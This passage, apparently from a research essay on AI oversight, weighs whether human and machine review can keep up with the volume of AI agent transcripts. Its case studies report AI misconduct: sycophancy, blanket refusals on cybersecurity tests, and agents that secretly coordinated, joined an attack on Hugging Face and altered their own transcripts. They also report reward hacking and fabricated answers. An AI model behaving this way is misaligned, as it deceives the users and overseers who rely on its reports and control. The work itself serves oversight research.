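Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) had two new teams review the same 5,000 documents, which lawyers had already labelled for a US government inquiry into a telecommunications merger. The new teams agreed on about 70% of the documents, but that figure includes all the documents that both considered irrelevant. They agreed on only 28% of the documents that at least one team marked relevant. Kappa works out at about 0.24, far below the 0.71 to 0.79 in the recent studies of AI safety labels.

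The original lawyers had marked about 10% of these documents as relevant, while the new teams marked 24% and 29%. This suggests that the teams disagreed partly because the new ones used a looser standard, perhaps because they knew less about the case, and not only because each team overlooked things. Nobody established which labels were right. Roitblat and colleagues also tested two computer systems, which matched the original labels on about 83% of documents, more often than either new team did. But a system that marked every document irrelevant would have matched about 90%, so this comparison is weak evidence of who was better at finding relevant documents.

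Grossman and Cormack (2011) had a better standard because they used results from a public evaluation in which a senior lawyer made the final decision on disputed documents. In technology-assisted review, people label some documents, and software learns from these labels which others to show them. Averaged over five topics, teams using this method found 77% of the relevant documents, and 85% of what they selected was relevant. Manual reviewers found 59%, and 32% of what they selected was relevant. The assisted teams' reviewers read about 2% of the collection.

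The manual reviewers raised many false alarms, as expected when relevant documents are rare. Their misses were less consistent, and on two of the five topics they found more of the relevant documents than the assisted teams did. Grossman and Cormack had selected the strongest assisted results, and Cormack had led one of the teams. Their study is good evidence that well-run software can beat ordinary manual review, but weaker evidence about what careful, well-briefed readers could achieve.

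### Seeing patterns in small samples

A reviewer who misses rare cases can still conclude too much from a few striking ones. People expect a small sample to resemble the whole much more closely than it usually does, which Tversky and Kahneman (1971) called a belief in the "law of small numbers."

In one of their surveys, they asked research psychologists to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had produced a statistically significant result (z = 2.23). The psychologists then estimated the probability that another 10 people, analyzed separately, would also give a significant result by a one-sided test. Their median estimate was 85%.

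The right answer is a little under one half. If the effect is as large as the first experiment suggested, the expected value of z shrinks with the square root of the sample size, to 2.23 × √(10/20), or about 1.58. A one-sided test needs 1.645, so the new result is slightly more likely to miss that threshold than to reach it. For 85% to be right, the true effect would have to be about 1.7 times the observed one. The people who gave these answers used statistics in their work.

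The survey tested intuitions about repeating an experiment, which isn't quite the same as noticing a pattern while reading, but the same intuitions would mislead a reviewer. Suppose a model is equally warm to older and younger users, and someone reads ten pairs of answers and notes which answer in each pair is warmer. About a third of the time, one group will come out ahead in at least seven of the ten pairs by chance alone. A person who believes in the law of small numbers will treat seven out of ten as a finding and may see no need to check it on new outputs.

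### How well the comparison fits AI review

People who review AI outputs have some advantages over Mackworth's volunteers, who couldn't reread a passage, search for a file name or run an agent's code. Reviewers usually can. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* similarly distinguishes brief signals from images that stay visible until the expert moves on. However, the low-prevalence effect also appears with images that stay visible, so unlimited time doesn't remove it. Many reviewers also have quotas, which bring back some of the time pressure.

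Other differences make AI review harder. A radiologist looks at a few images and knows what cancer tends to look like, whereas an agent's transcript may contain one dishonest step among 60 ordinary ones, and the reviewer may not know what form the dishonesty will take. Fluent writing also makes problems harder to notice. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed more factual errors in confident answers, and a dishonest step may come with a plausible explanation of why it is harmless, unlike a search target in a laboratory.

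Automated flags affect how rare true cases are in the material that people read. If half of the flagged transcripts contain misconduct, reviewers face the prevalence at which people in these experiments had the lowest miss rate. If only one flag in 100 is correct, true cases are still rare, and reviewers may dismiss the real one along with the rest. In an opinion article, *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point to computer security, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. Those analysts do a job very similar to the one that AI developers are now creating.

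A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could plant the same 50 cases of misconduct in two sets of agent transcripts, so that misconduct appears in half of one set and 1% of the other, and randomly assign each reviewer to one set. They could also vary the length of the sessions to separate the effects of fatigue and rarity. The second set would be hard to review because it would need 5,000 transcripts, and at 20,000 words each, one reviewer would take about 7,000 hours to read them. Evans and colleagues faced the same obstacle with X-rays, so they hid their cases in work that the hospital was already doing. A company with a permanent review team could do the same.

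## Cases in which reviewers faced more AI output than they could read

Several organisations have described how they dealt with more AI output than their staff could read. Unlike in the experiments, nobody had planted the cases, so nobody knew in advance how many there were.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it a few days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May, OpenAI said the model had also fuelled people's anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

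Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that ChatGPT users liked the new version. Some of the experienced testers who talked to the model said it felt slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test that measured sycophancy.

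OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few people's impressions against favourable totals. It went with the totals and later called this the wrong decision.

A larger trial probably wouldn't have helped, because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also started using ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and thinks this weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. So users' approval helped train the model and was then part of the evidence that it was ready.

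The testers look perceptive in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about versions that turn out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about most updates, their unease is weak evidence on its own. It could still have led OpenAI to run a test, such as giving the old and new versions the same prompts, in which users proposed bad plans, and counting how often each version approved. A few hundred answers from each version would probably have been enough to show a rise in approvals from 20% to 30%.

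### UK AISI's 6,390 transcripts

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, followed up its readers' impressions with counts. It had tested nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Each model attempted each task ten times, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long. If the transcripts averaged 10,000 words, one person would need about 4,500 hours to read them all, or more than two years of full-time work.

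The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks, looking for signs that something other than a lack of skill had caused the failures. Some models had refused outright, and one had written a resignation letter. Others had tried for a while and then given up, asked for help or summarised their progress without continuing.

The researchers then measured all the transcripts by computer. About 30% of those from one model, which they called B4, were roughly 800 messages long. In these transcripts, 95% of B4's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually entered in the tool for submitting the flag. B4 used this tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These refusals counted as failures to solve the task in the pass rate.

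UK AISI considers this a serious fault in its results, because it couldn't tell whether B4 could solve tasks the model hadn't attempted. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded in any of its ten attempts, so the effect of the refusals on B4's score depends on how they were spread across tasks. If B4 refused at random, it still made about seven real attempts at each task, and its score would hardly have changed. But if it refused the same tasks every time, it never tried about 21 of the 71. UK AISI says B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate without the fault, but it didn't rerun the tests to find out.

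The counts also showed that two models from one developer hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to "high". UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter summary of the study, reports that two agents used a tool on fewer than half of their turns, despite instructions to use one on every turn.

The study could easily have missed cheating, because the researchers read only failed attempts by hand, and an agent that got a flag by cheating would have counted as successful. They also had a language model check for particular statements, such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided", but only in attempts at ten unsolved and ten solved tasks. The model didn't read the agents' commands or their private reasoning.

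Checking 90 failed attempts for one statement cost only about £30, so checking all 6,390 transcripts would have cost roughly £2,100. But the researchers had to know which statement to look for. They also acknowledge that they followed no fixed sampling procedure when reading transcripts manually, so they couldn't put an upper limit on how common an unseen problem might be.

### Faulty tasks in an airline test

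Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found an even larger distortion in τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent works as an airline's customer service representative serving a simulated customer. The score estimates how likely an agent is to succeed at the same task five times out of five, averaged over 50 tasks.

The researchers first searched the results of 13 models for tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often. They then used two language models to help read the records of the agents' work, and checked each task by hand. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline policy that the agent had to follow, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy prohibited. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous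 instructions. The other eight had database or grading errors, including one in which the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original score had understated performance by nearly half. There were 25 faulty tasks and 25 others, so the faulty ones must have averaged about 1.6%.

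But removing the hardest half of a test with no faults would also raise the average score, and Kirgis and colleagues had looked for faults in the tasks where agents did worst. Their result therefore depends on whether the excluded tasks were faulty. A team at Amazon had separately reviewed the same 50 tasks and flagged 24, including 20 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues excluded. The two teams agreed on 82% of the tasks, with a kappa of about 0.64. This is good evidence that most of the faults are real, although the teams disagreed about some of them.

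The records also showed differences that weren't visible in the scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for something the policy didn't allow. That comparison comes from only 13 tasks and relies on a language model's judgments, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

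In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and methods.

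The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of ordinary English, which would take about 52 hours to read. If the investigators had read for ten hours a day and done nothing else, they could have finished three or four transcripts of that length in the time they had. One person working full-time would need about 34 years to read 1,300 of them.

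The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 of computing credits. They searched all the transcripts 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack, deceiving people or helping other agents. For each section of a transcript, the model listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of others, and wrote up its conclusions.

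The three investigators read many of the messages and parts of many transcripts themselves. An AI agent had usually selected those parts, but the investigators also read some chosen at random and some that OpenAI's researchers had pointed out. The investigators don't say how much they read in total. The AI agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to read properly. For three of the 12 searches, the investigators had too little time to read and use much of the analysis.

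The reviewers checked the AI agents' work by hand where they could, but this was difficult because short passages made little sense without the surrounding text. To check whether they had the right transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for who wrote each one. It identified the writers of 99. This suggests that few relevant agents were missing from the set, though the sample is small enough that the true share could be as low as about 95%. The check doesn't show whether the AI agents interpreted the transcripts correctly.

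Wijk and colleagues report that one AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, which the investigators didn't notice for some time, and that another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, which could make their behaviour look more innocent than it was. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

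Agents had also altered parts of at least 96 transcripts, and the search for such changes missed some that the investigators knew about.

The findings changed considerably as more transcripts became available. On their first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and later received another 200 or so. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, they randomly sampled 100 messages. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to an author in their transcripts. OpenAI later estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

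OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. With these, the investigators could for the first time trace most messages between agents and see how organised the work had been. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was a project stage. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to a coordinator that had sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Someone could have read one of the early transcripts very carefully without discovering this, because the evidence was in other agents' transcripts.

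The investigators could still have missed rare behaviour. They searched for agents that tried to warn people about the attack and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. Wijk and colleagues say their searches could also have overlooked more serious deception of people, especially if it happened only a few times. They didn't examine what the agents did after 13 July, which was outside the agreed scope.

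### Reading 900 traces by hand

For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) analysed 900 agent transcripts, or traces, by hand. The traces came from three models working on ten tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases. Roig chose 30 at random from the roughly 240 traces for each model on each task. If a typical trace contained 15,000 words, reading all 900 in full would take about 945 hours, or nearly six months of full-time work.

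An automated grader had already decided which attempts succeeded, so Roig read the traces to learn why. Roig noted patterns as they appeared, rather than starting with a list of faults, and checked whether those found in later models also occurred in earlier ones. One recurring fault was inventing a substitute for missing information. For example, when a database had no record of a company, DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes reported another company's figures because its name was similar, although the correct answer was zero. A reader could not have told from the final number alone where it came from.

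Reading also showed how some attempts succeeded. On a task that involved calculating customers' average age, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts. In 21 of those successes, it first guessed the wrong column name, got an obviously impossible result such as an average age of zero, and corrected itself. On a harder version with four spreadsheets, it succeeded only twice. In half of its 28 failures, it ended by repeating meaningless text.

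A separate test supports Roig's explanation of the missing-company errors. In an easier version of the database task, the instructions told the model to inspect the database first and to answer zero if a company was missing. DeepSeek's average success rate rose from 53% to 88%. The instructions changed two things at once, so the results don't show how much each helped, but they suggest that the problem found by reading the traces was real and correctable.

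With 30 traces per model and task, Roig could easily have missed rare faults. A mistake that a model makes in 1% of its attempts has only a 26% chance of appearing in 30 traces. DeepSeek succeeded in all 30 attempts at one of the database tasks, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

The reading also can't support all of Roig's conclusions. Roig argues that recovering from errors predicts success better than getting things right the first time. This is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of three models whose recovery skills were rated from "low" to "very high". Any other quality that ranked the three models in the same order would predict their success equally well. Roig also describes the method without mentioning a second person who coded the same traces, so another reader might have sorted the failures differently.

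### How the patterns came to light

In most of these cases, people needed both reading and counting to find a pattern and understand it:

| Pattern | First sign | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users | Testers felt that something was off | Users' reactions after release |
| B4 refused many tasks | Researchers read failed attempts | Message counts and searches for refusals |
| Half of the airline tasks were faulty | Unusual success rates across 13 models | Reading the records and checking each task |
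| Agents organised joint projects | Early transcripts and messages | Tracing messages through nearly all the transcripts |
| Models replaced missing companies | Roig read individual traces | A test with clearer instructions |

A few transcripts were enough to reveal the most common faults. B4 refused in about 30% of its attempts, so someone who read ten random transcripts would have had a 97% chance of seeing a refusal. In the airline test, a single failed attempt looked like an agent's mistake, but the results of many agents suggested that something was wrong with the task. The researchers then had to read the records to find out what it was.

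The agents' joint projects were harder to recognise because the evidence was spread across many transcripts. Reading a random tenth of the transcripts would have given a reasonable estimate of how many agents joined the attack. But if one agent sent a message and another acted on it, the sample would have had only about a 1% chance of including both transcripts. Random samples are therefore a poor way to find out how agents work together, even when they are large enough to measure individual behaviour.

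Outside events and luck also helped reviewers find problems. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's sycophancy only after the public had used the model. The METR and Redwood investigators already knew about the attack on Hugging Face when they arrived, so their work is weak evidence of whether routine review would have discovered it. Some of their discoveries were accidental. Their search for hidden communication between agents missed one method, which they found while searching for attempts to delete messages.

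How much reviewers need to read depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues point out that it takes less evidence to prove that an incident occurred than to estimate how often it occurs. A few confirmed cases are enough to establish that a coding agent sometimes deletes a database, so a search for such cases should focus on avoiding misses. When an evaluator wants to estimate a rate or show that a behaviour affects success, false alarms matter too.

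A few transcripts could establish that agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the figure of 700 participants depends on a language model's labels. A moderate error rate wouldn't change that figure much. If the model had wrongly flagged 5% of the roughly 600 agents that didn't take part, it would have added only about 30 to the total. Errors matter far more for the finding that between three and six agents considered warning someone, because a few missed cases could double the number.

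These cases cannot show how often reviewers miss a pattern, because nobody reports a pattern they haven't found. Organisations also choose which investigations to publish, and they may be more willing to describe a fault they understand than an inconclusive search. GPT-4o's flattery became known because it was obvious enough for users to object. If the same update had also made the model slightly less accurate without users noticing, OpenAI's account would probably not have mentioned it.

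## Tests of language models that read outputs on reviewers' behalf

A team with more transcripts than it can read can give them to a language model, as the METR and Redwood investigators did with most of theirs. The model can check every transcript for a behaviour the team wants to find or, if the team doesn't know what to look for, describe each transcript and group the descriptions so that people can look for something unexpected. Either way, people have much less to read, but they have to check whether the model's labels are right.

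### Checking every transcript for one behaviour

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a team define its purpose, organise the transcripts in a database, read some of them, turn the purpose into a precise question, build a scanner, validate it and then use the results. A scanner is any automatic way of detecting something in a transcript, from a keyword search to a language-model grader. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool, can run scanners on thousands of transcripts at once. Its ready-made scanners look for refusals, signs that a model knows it is in a test, and attempts to use unavailable tools, according to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*.

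Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the steps on cybersecurity tests in which models had done unexpectedly badly. They read some low-scoring transcripts and found agents that declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed clear refusals because the models refused in so many ways. So they wrote instructions for a language-model grader with four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. In early trials, the grader sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading the transcript, so they had to state explicitly that its job was to grade.

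To validate the grader, they compared it with a researcher's labels on 400 samples. The grader chose the same one of the four labels 99% of the time. On whether there was a refusal at all, it had an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

A score of 0.998 on 400 samples allows only one error, which is a very good result for detecting something as common as refusals were. At least 200 of the samples must have contained refusals, leaving at most 200 without them. Even with no false alarms on those, the true false-alarm rate could still be 1.5%, which could be a serious problem for a grader that looks for something rare.

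After reviewing the results, Dubois and colleagues widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that gave up by claiming a task couldn't be solved. They then tested the revised grader against the same validation set. New transcripts would have been a better test, because the researchers had changed the definition in response to the old ones.

They also advise teams to ask the grader to explain its reasoning before it gives a label and to cite the relevant lines, because graders sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Reviewers should check some transcripts that the grader didn't flag, to see what it missed. Teams should repeat the validation whenever they change the grader's model.

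A grader's instructions can also cover too much. Reward hacking means getting a high score by gaming the scoring instead of doing the task. *RH-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for graders that look for reward hacking, but its standard instructions also include deliberate underperformance, deception and flattery of evaluators. The grader gives a single probability from 0 to 100 for all of them together, so a good overall result could hide poor detection of, for example, underperformance. The team must also choose the probability at which to flag a transcript. A lower cut-off catches more real cases but produces more false alarms.

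### Finding patterns that nobody has named

Reviewers who have no particular behaviour in mind can use a language model to summarise each transcript, group similar summaries and describe what each group has in common. They should then test the descriptions on transcripts that were not used to produce them, because with enough groups, some will look striking by chance. Anthropic used the first three steps in Clio, a 2024 system that let staff see what people used its Claude models for without reading the conversations.

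In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated grounded theory, a method social scientists have used since the 1960s. Researchers using this method start without a list of categories. They label what they see, group the labels, and revise the groups as they read more, until new material adds nothing new.

In the automated version, AutoTraceGT, an AI agent reads each transcript and writes labels of two to five words, each with a short quotation as evidence. A second agent groups the labels from a batch of transcripts into categories, and a third merges these with the categories from earlier batches. When two batches in a row add almost no new categories, the system stops and writes an account of how the categories relate to each other.

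Lu and colleagues compared the results with lists of failures that human experts had made from about 500 transcripts in each of three tests:

| Test | Experts' failure types that AutoTraceGT covered | Individual failures whose explanation it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 75.0% | 82.4% |
| General assistant tasks (GAIA) | 73.7% | 58.0% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 90.9% | 87.9% |

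AutoTraceGT also found patterns that weren't on the experts' lists. In the household tasks, agents sometimes took no action when they had to take one, while the experts had listed only invalid and impossible actions. In GAIA, agents announced a change of plan and then didn't make it. In the shopping tasks, agents switched rapidly between paging through results and starting again, without learning from either. The experts had grouped this with other problems that need different solutions, under "inefficient plan".

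The coverage figures depend on GPT-5's judgments of whether a category matched an expert's explanation. AutoTraceGT ran on the related GPT-5-mini, so the two models may tend to treat the same things as matches. Better evidence comes from Lu and colleagues' three runs of the system on separate sets of transcripts. The three lists of categories resembled each other much more than they resembled lists from other tests or models, which suggests that many of the categories reflect real patterns rather than noise.

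The stopping rule is less convincing as evidence that a list is complete. AutoTraceGT merges a new category into an existing one whenever they are compatible, so additions would become rarer as the list grew even if agents kept doing new things. Also, if the last two batches totalled 100 transcripts, a behaviour that occurs in up to 3% of transcripts could easily have been absent from both.

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, helped people find a fault in InterCode, a benchmark for assessing cyber risk. The test environment lacked software packages that agents tried to use. In a single transcript, a missing package looks like an ordinary failed command. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, which removed about 30% of its failures. This improvement is stronger evidence that the missing packages were causing failures than another reader's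 agreement would have been, because it comes from testing the fix.

Sometimes the pattern is something an agent didn't do. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) studied a single run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to do machine-learning research and write a paper about it. The agent and its 79 helpers produced almost 13 million tokens, which would take a person about 680 hours to read. Language models labelled what the agents were doing at each stage. The timeline showed mainly operational work and writing, with little sign that the agents spent a sustained period developing hypotheses. Each label links to the original text, so a reviewer can check any stage that looks doubtful. But to confirm that something is missing, the reviewer has to trust the labels for the rest of the run or read most of it.

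Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that graders who read one transcript at a time miss other patterns, which appear only when several transcripts are compared. Counting can help reveal such patterns. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of training sessions in which developers looked for large numbers of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that an agent could earn that score by giving the same answer every time. Every one to three days, the developers checked between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions in this and other ways. They also reconstructed the three best sessions of each environment to see what the agent had actually done, and they confirmed every finding in the raw records before acting on it.

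### Graders that match people as well as people match each other

To decide whether a grader is good enough to replace a reviewer, researchers often ask whether it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, made this comparison for a scheme that sorts agents' behaviour into 10 kinds of action and 46 narrower ones. Two of the researchers labelled 20 sentences, and a language model's labels were compared with those of one of them:

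| Level of detail | Kappa between two people | Kappa between model and person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 46 narrower actions | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The model did almost as well as a second person on the narrower actions. But the test used only 20 sentences, so the gap on the 10 broad actions is probably about two sentences. The sentences came from research papers describing agents, and such papers are much tidier than transcripts. Automated labels agreed less closely with people on Wang and colleagues' difficult records, even about refusals.

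Even a perfect result on this test wouldn't show that a grader makes the same kinds of mistakes as people. Two reviewers who each misjudge a random 10% of transcripts agree 82% of the time, as in the earlier example. A grader that is right 90% of the time will also agree with each of them 82% of the time, even if all its mistakes are on transcripts where the agent gave a plausible excuse for cheating.

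Across a million transcripts, the reviewers and the grader would each produce about 100,000 wrong labels. The reviewers' mistakes would be scattered, and a second person would catch most of them. The grader would accept the same excuse every time, and running it again would probably give the same answer. If a developer then used the grader's labels in training, the model could learn to make excuses.

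People may also accept the excuse, in which case the grader would agree with them even more often. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who warn that an agent usually sends reviewers its code with its own account of what it did and why, and argue that reviewers tend to accept this account. The analysis draws on companies' public documents rather than an experiment, so this claim still needs testing. A grader that reads the same account could make the same mistake, and its agreement with the reviewers would then be falsely reassuring.

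Using several graders helps only if their mistakes differ. Dubois and colleagues note that graders can favour longer outputs, as people do, and outputs from models similar to themselves. Pilditch and colleagues built software that records how often a grader repeats its own label and how often different graders agree, but they stress that neither rate shows the labels are valid.

For some behaviours, researchers can create transcripts in which they know whether the behaviour occurred. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tests a detector for agents that reach an answer without doing the work. In the most common form, an agent stated the correct value although it hadn't calculated it or read it anywhere. To see what the detector would miss, the researchers inserted correct values into runs that it had passed. It flagged 36 of the 38 runs in which nothing supported the value. It also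 wrongly flagged 2 of the 45 in which the agent's code had produced the value. These results apply to one form of cheating, and the detector might do much worse on others.

The researchers also checked by hand every flag for two of the models, Sonnet and GPT-Sol, and all 63 were correct. GPT-Sol had reached its answer without doing the work in about half of the 97 tasks, including 10 of the 21 that were counted as passes in the final scores.

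The results for Gemini are much less certain. The published percentages imply that the detector flagged 25 of Gemini's 97 runs and gave no verdict on 28, so the true rate could be anywhere from 25.8% to 54.6%, even if every verdict was correct.

### How many flags people have to check

Reward hacking can be much rarer than it was in those tests. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports an audit of 4,352 agent runs that confirmed only four cases, all in repeated attempts at the same task. The audit counted a case only if a specific action could be tied to manipulation of the scoring, so the true number may be higher.

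A grader's usefulness depends heavily on this rate. Suppose it catches 95% of real cases, about the same share as in the test with inserted values, and wrongly flags 2% of the other runs. (The test suggests a false-alarm rate of about 4%, but with only 45 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 15%.) Out of 10,000 runs, people would have to check:

| Share of runs with reward hacking | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
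|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 1 in 8 | 1,188 | 175 | 87% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 4 in 4,352 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

In the bottom row, the grader has reduced 10,000 runs to 209 and kept nearly all the real cases. If it marks the relevant passage and each flag takes 15 minutes to check, one person can finish in about 52 hours. Even that may be too much work. Help Net Security reports that people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week of internal coding agents' work, and at that pace 209 flags would take about seven weeks.

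The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09% for half of the flags in the bottom row to be correct. The team could raise the cut-off, which would miss more real cases, or have another grader check the flags. Otherwise, only one in 23 of the flags reviewers see would be a real case, which is rare enough for the low-prevalence effect to matter.

Misses are much harder to measure than false alarms, which people can count by reading only the flagged runs. Suppose the flags lead to nine real cases. To be 95% confident that the grader missed fewer than nine others, and so caught more than half, reviewers would have to read about 2,800 of the roughly 9,800 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and find no real cases. If each transcript were 20,000 words long, this would take nearly 3,900 hours.

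For a million runs with the same rates, reviewers would need to read only about 3,400 unflagged runs. The amount of reading needed to show that a grader works therefore depends mostly on how rare the behaviour is and hardly at all on the size of the collection. Inserting known cases requires much less reading, but someone has to guess what real cases look like.

### Correcting a grader's count with human labels

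A team that wants to know how common a behaviour is can use an imperfect grader if it also has a small random sample of human labels. It runs the grader on everything and uses the sample to correct the total. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = share of all transcripts flagged + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample

where a label is 1 if the behaviour is present and 0 if it isn't.

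Suppose a grader flags 12,000 of 100,000 transcripts, or 12%, and people label a random 1,000 of them. Only the grader flagged the behaviour in 40 of the 1,000, and only the person did in 10. The average difference is (10 − 40) / 1,000, or −3 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 9%.

The uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from two places:

variance = variance of the machine labels / N + variance of the differences / n

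where N is the 100,000 transcripts and n is the 1,000 with human labels. The first term is tiny because N is so large. The second is small if people and the grader rarely differ. Here they differ on 5% of the sample, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points. The human labels alone would have given the same 9% but with a margin of 1.8 points, and the team would have needed about 1,630 of them to reach 1.4.

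The benefit depends on the quality of the grader. If it differed from people on only 10 of the 1,000 transcripts, the combination would be worth about 7,600 human labels. If it differed on 100, the team would do slightly better to ignore the grader and use only the human labels. (A refined version of the method avoids this by giving a poor grader less weight.)

Rare behaviour is a problem here too. If the true rate is 0.1% and the grader wrongly flags 2% of transcripts, a random sample of 1,000 would leave a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, nine times the true rate. The team would have to separately check many of the flagged transcripts and a large sample of the unflagged ones.

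The correction also assumes that the human labels are right. The same 1,000 labels could arise if the grader made no mistakes and the reviewers missed 40 real cases and wrongly reported 10 others. The true rate would then be 12%, but the method would still give 9%, with a range of 7.6% to 10.4%. More labels from the same reviewers would narrow the range around the wrong number.

Investigating the 50 disputed transcripts would show who is right, though it wouldn't reveal cases that both had missed.

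Human errors of this size are realistic. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tried to correct false statements by an Italian language model. Their program checked the answers by searching for particular words, so it couldn't recognise a paraphrase or a denial. They therefore had two people label 25 answers independently. The two agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was now correct, with a kappa of 0.68. On a five-level scale, kappa was only 0.54, so Davide and Collovà reported only the simpler result.

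If the two people were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 84% agreement implies that each was right about 91% of the time. In the example of 100,000 transcripts, the grader and the reviewers differed on only 5%. Reviewers who are wrong about 9% of the time can't determine whether they or the grader made the mistake in those cases. The team would need a more careful standard, such as having several people discuss each disputed case or checking what the agent actually did.

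### Whether machine reading removes the limit

On the optimistic view, machine reading has largely removed the limit on volume. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI uses a model to check about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with results about 30 minutes later, which no human team could do. For a common behaviour, a few hundred human labels are enough to validate a grader, which can then read the next million transcripts. Sometimes a team needs almost no human labels, as when missing packages in InterCode explained many of the failures.

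Pilditch and colleagues are more cautious. They agree that reviewers' time can't grow as fast as the volume of transcripts, but they warn that using a grader risks "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". They note that a grader produces more text to interpret, that this text can sound too confident, and that the grader's errors are hard to verify. The choice of grader, instructions and unit of analysis can also change the findings, even though each choice may look reasonable.

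Validation also goes out of date. When a developer introduces a new model, the behaviour being monitored changes immediately, but the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old model until someone updates them. A new grader also needs to be validated.

The optimistic view seems right for common behaviours and for faults that a team can confirm with a simple experiment. For rare misconduct, the reading that people must still do is mostly to validate the grader, which takes less reading than before but still a lot. Suppose a developer updates its model ten times a year and, after each update, reads 3,400 unflagged transcripts of 20,000 words each to check what its grader missed. This would take about 47,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of about two dozen people. A large company could afford that, but its reviewers would spend nearly all their time on transcripts that contain no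 misconduct.
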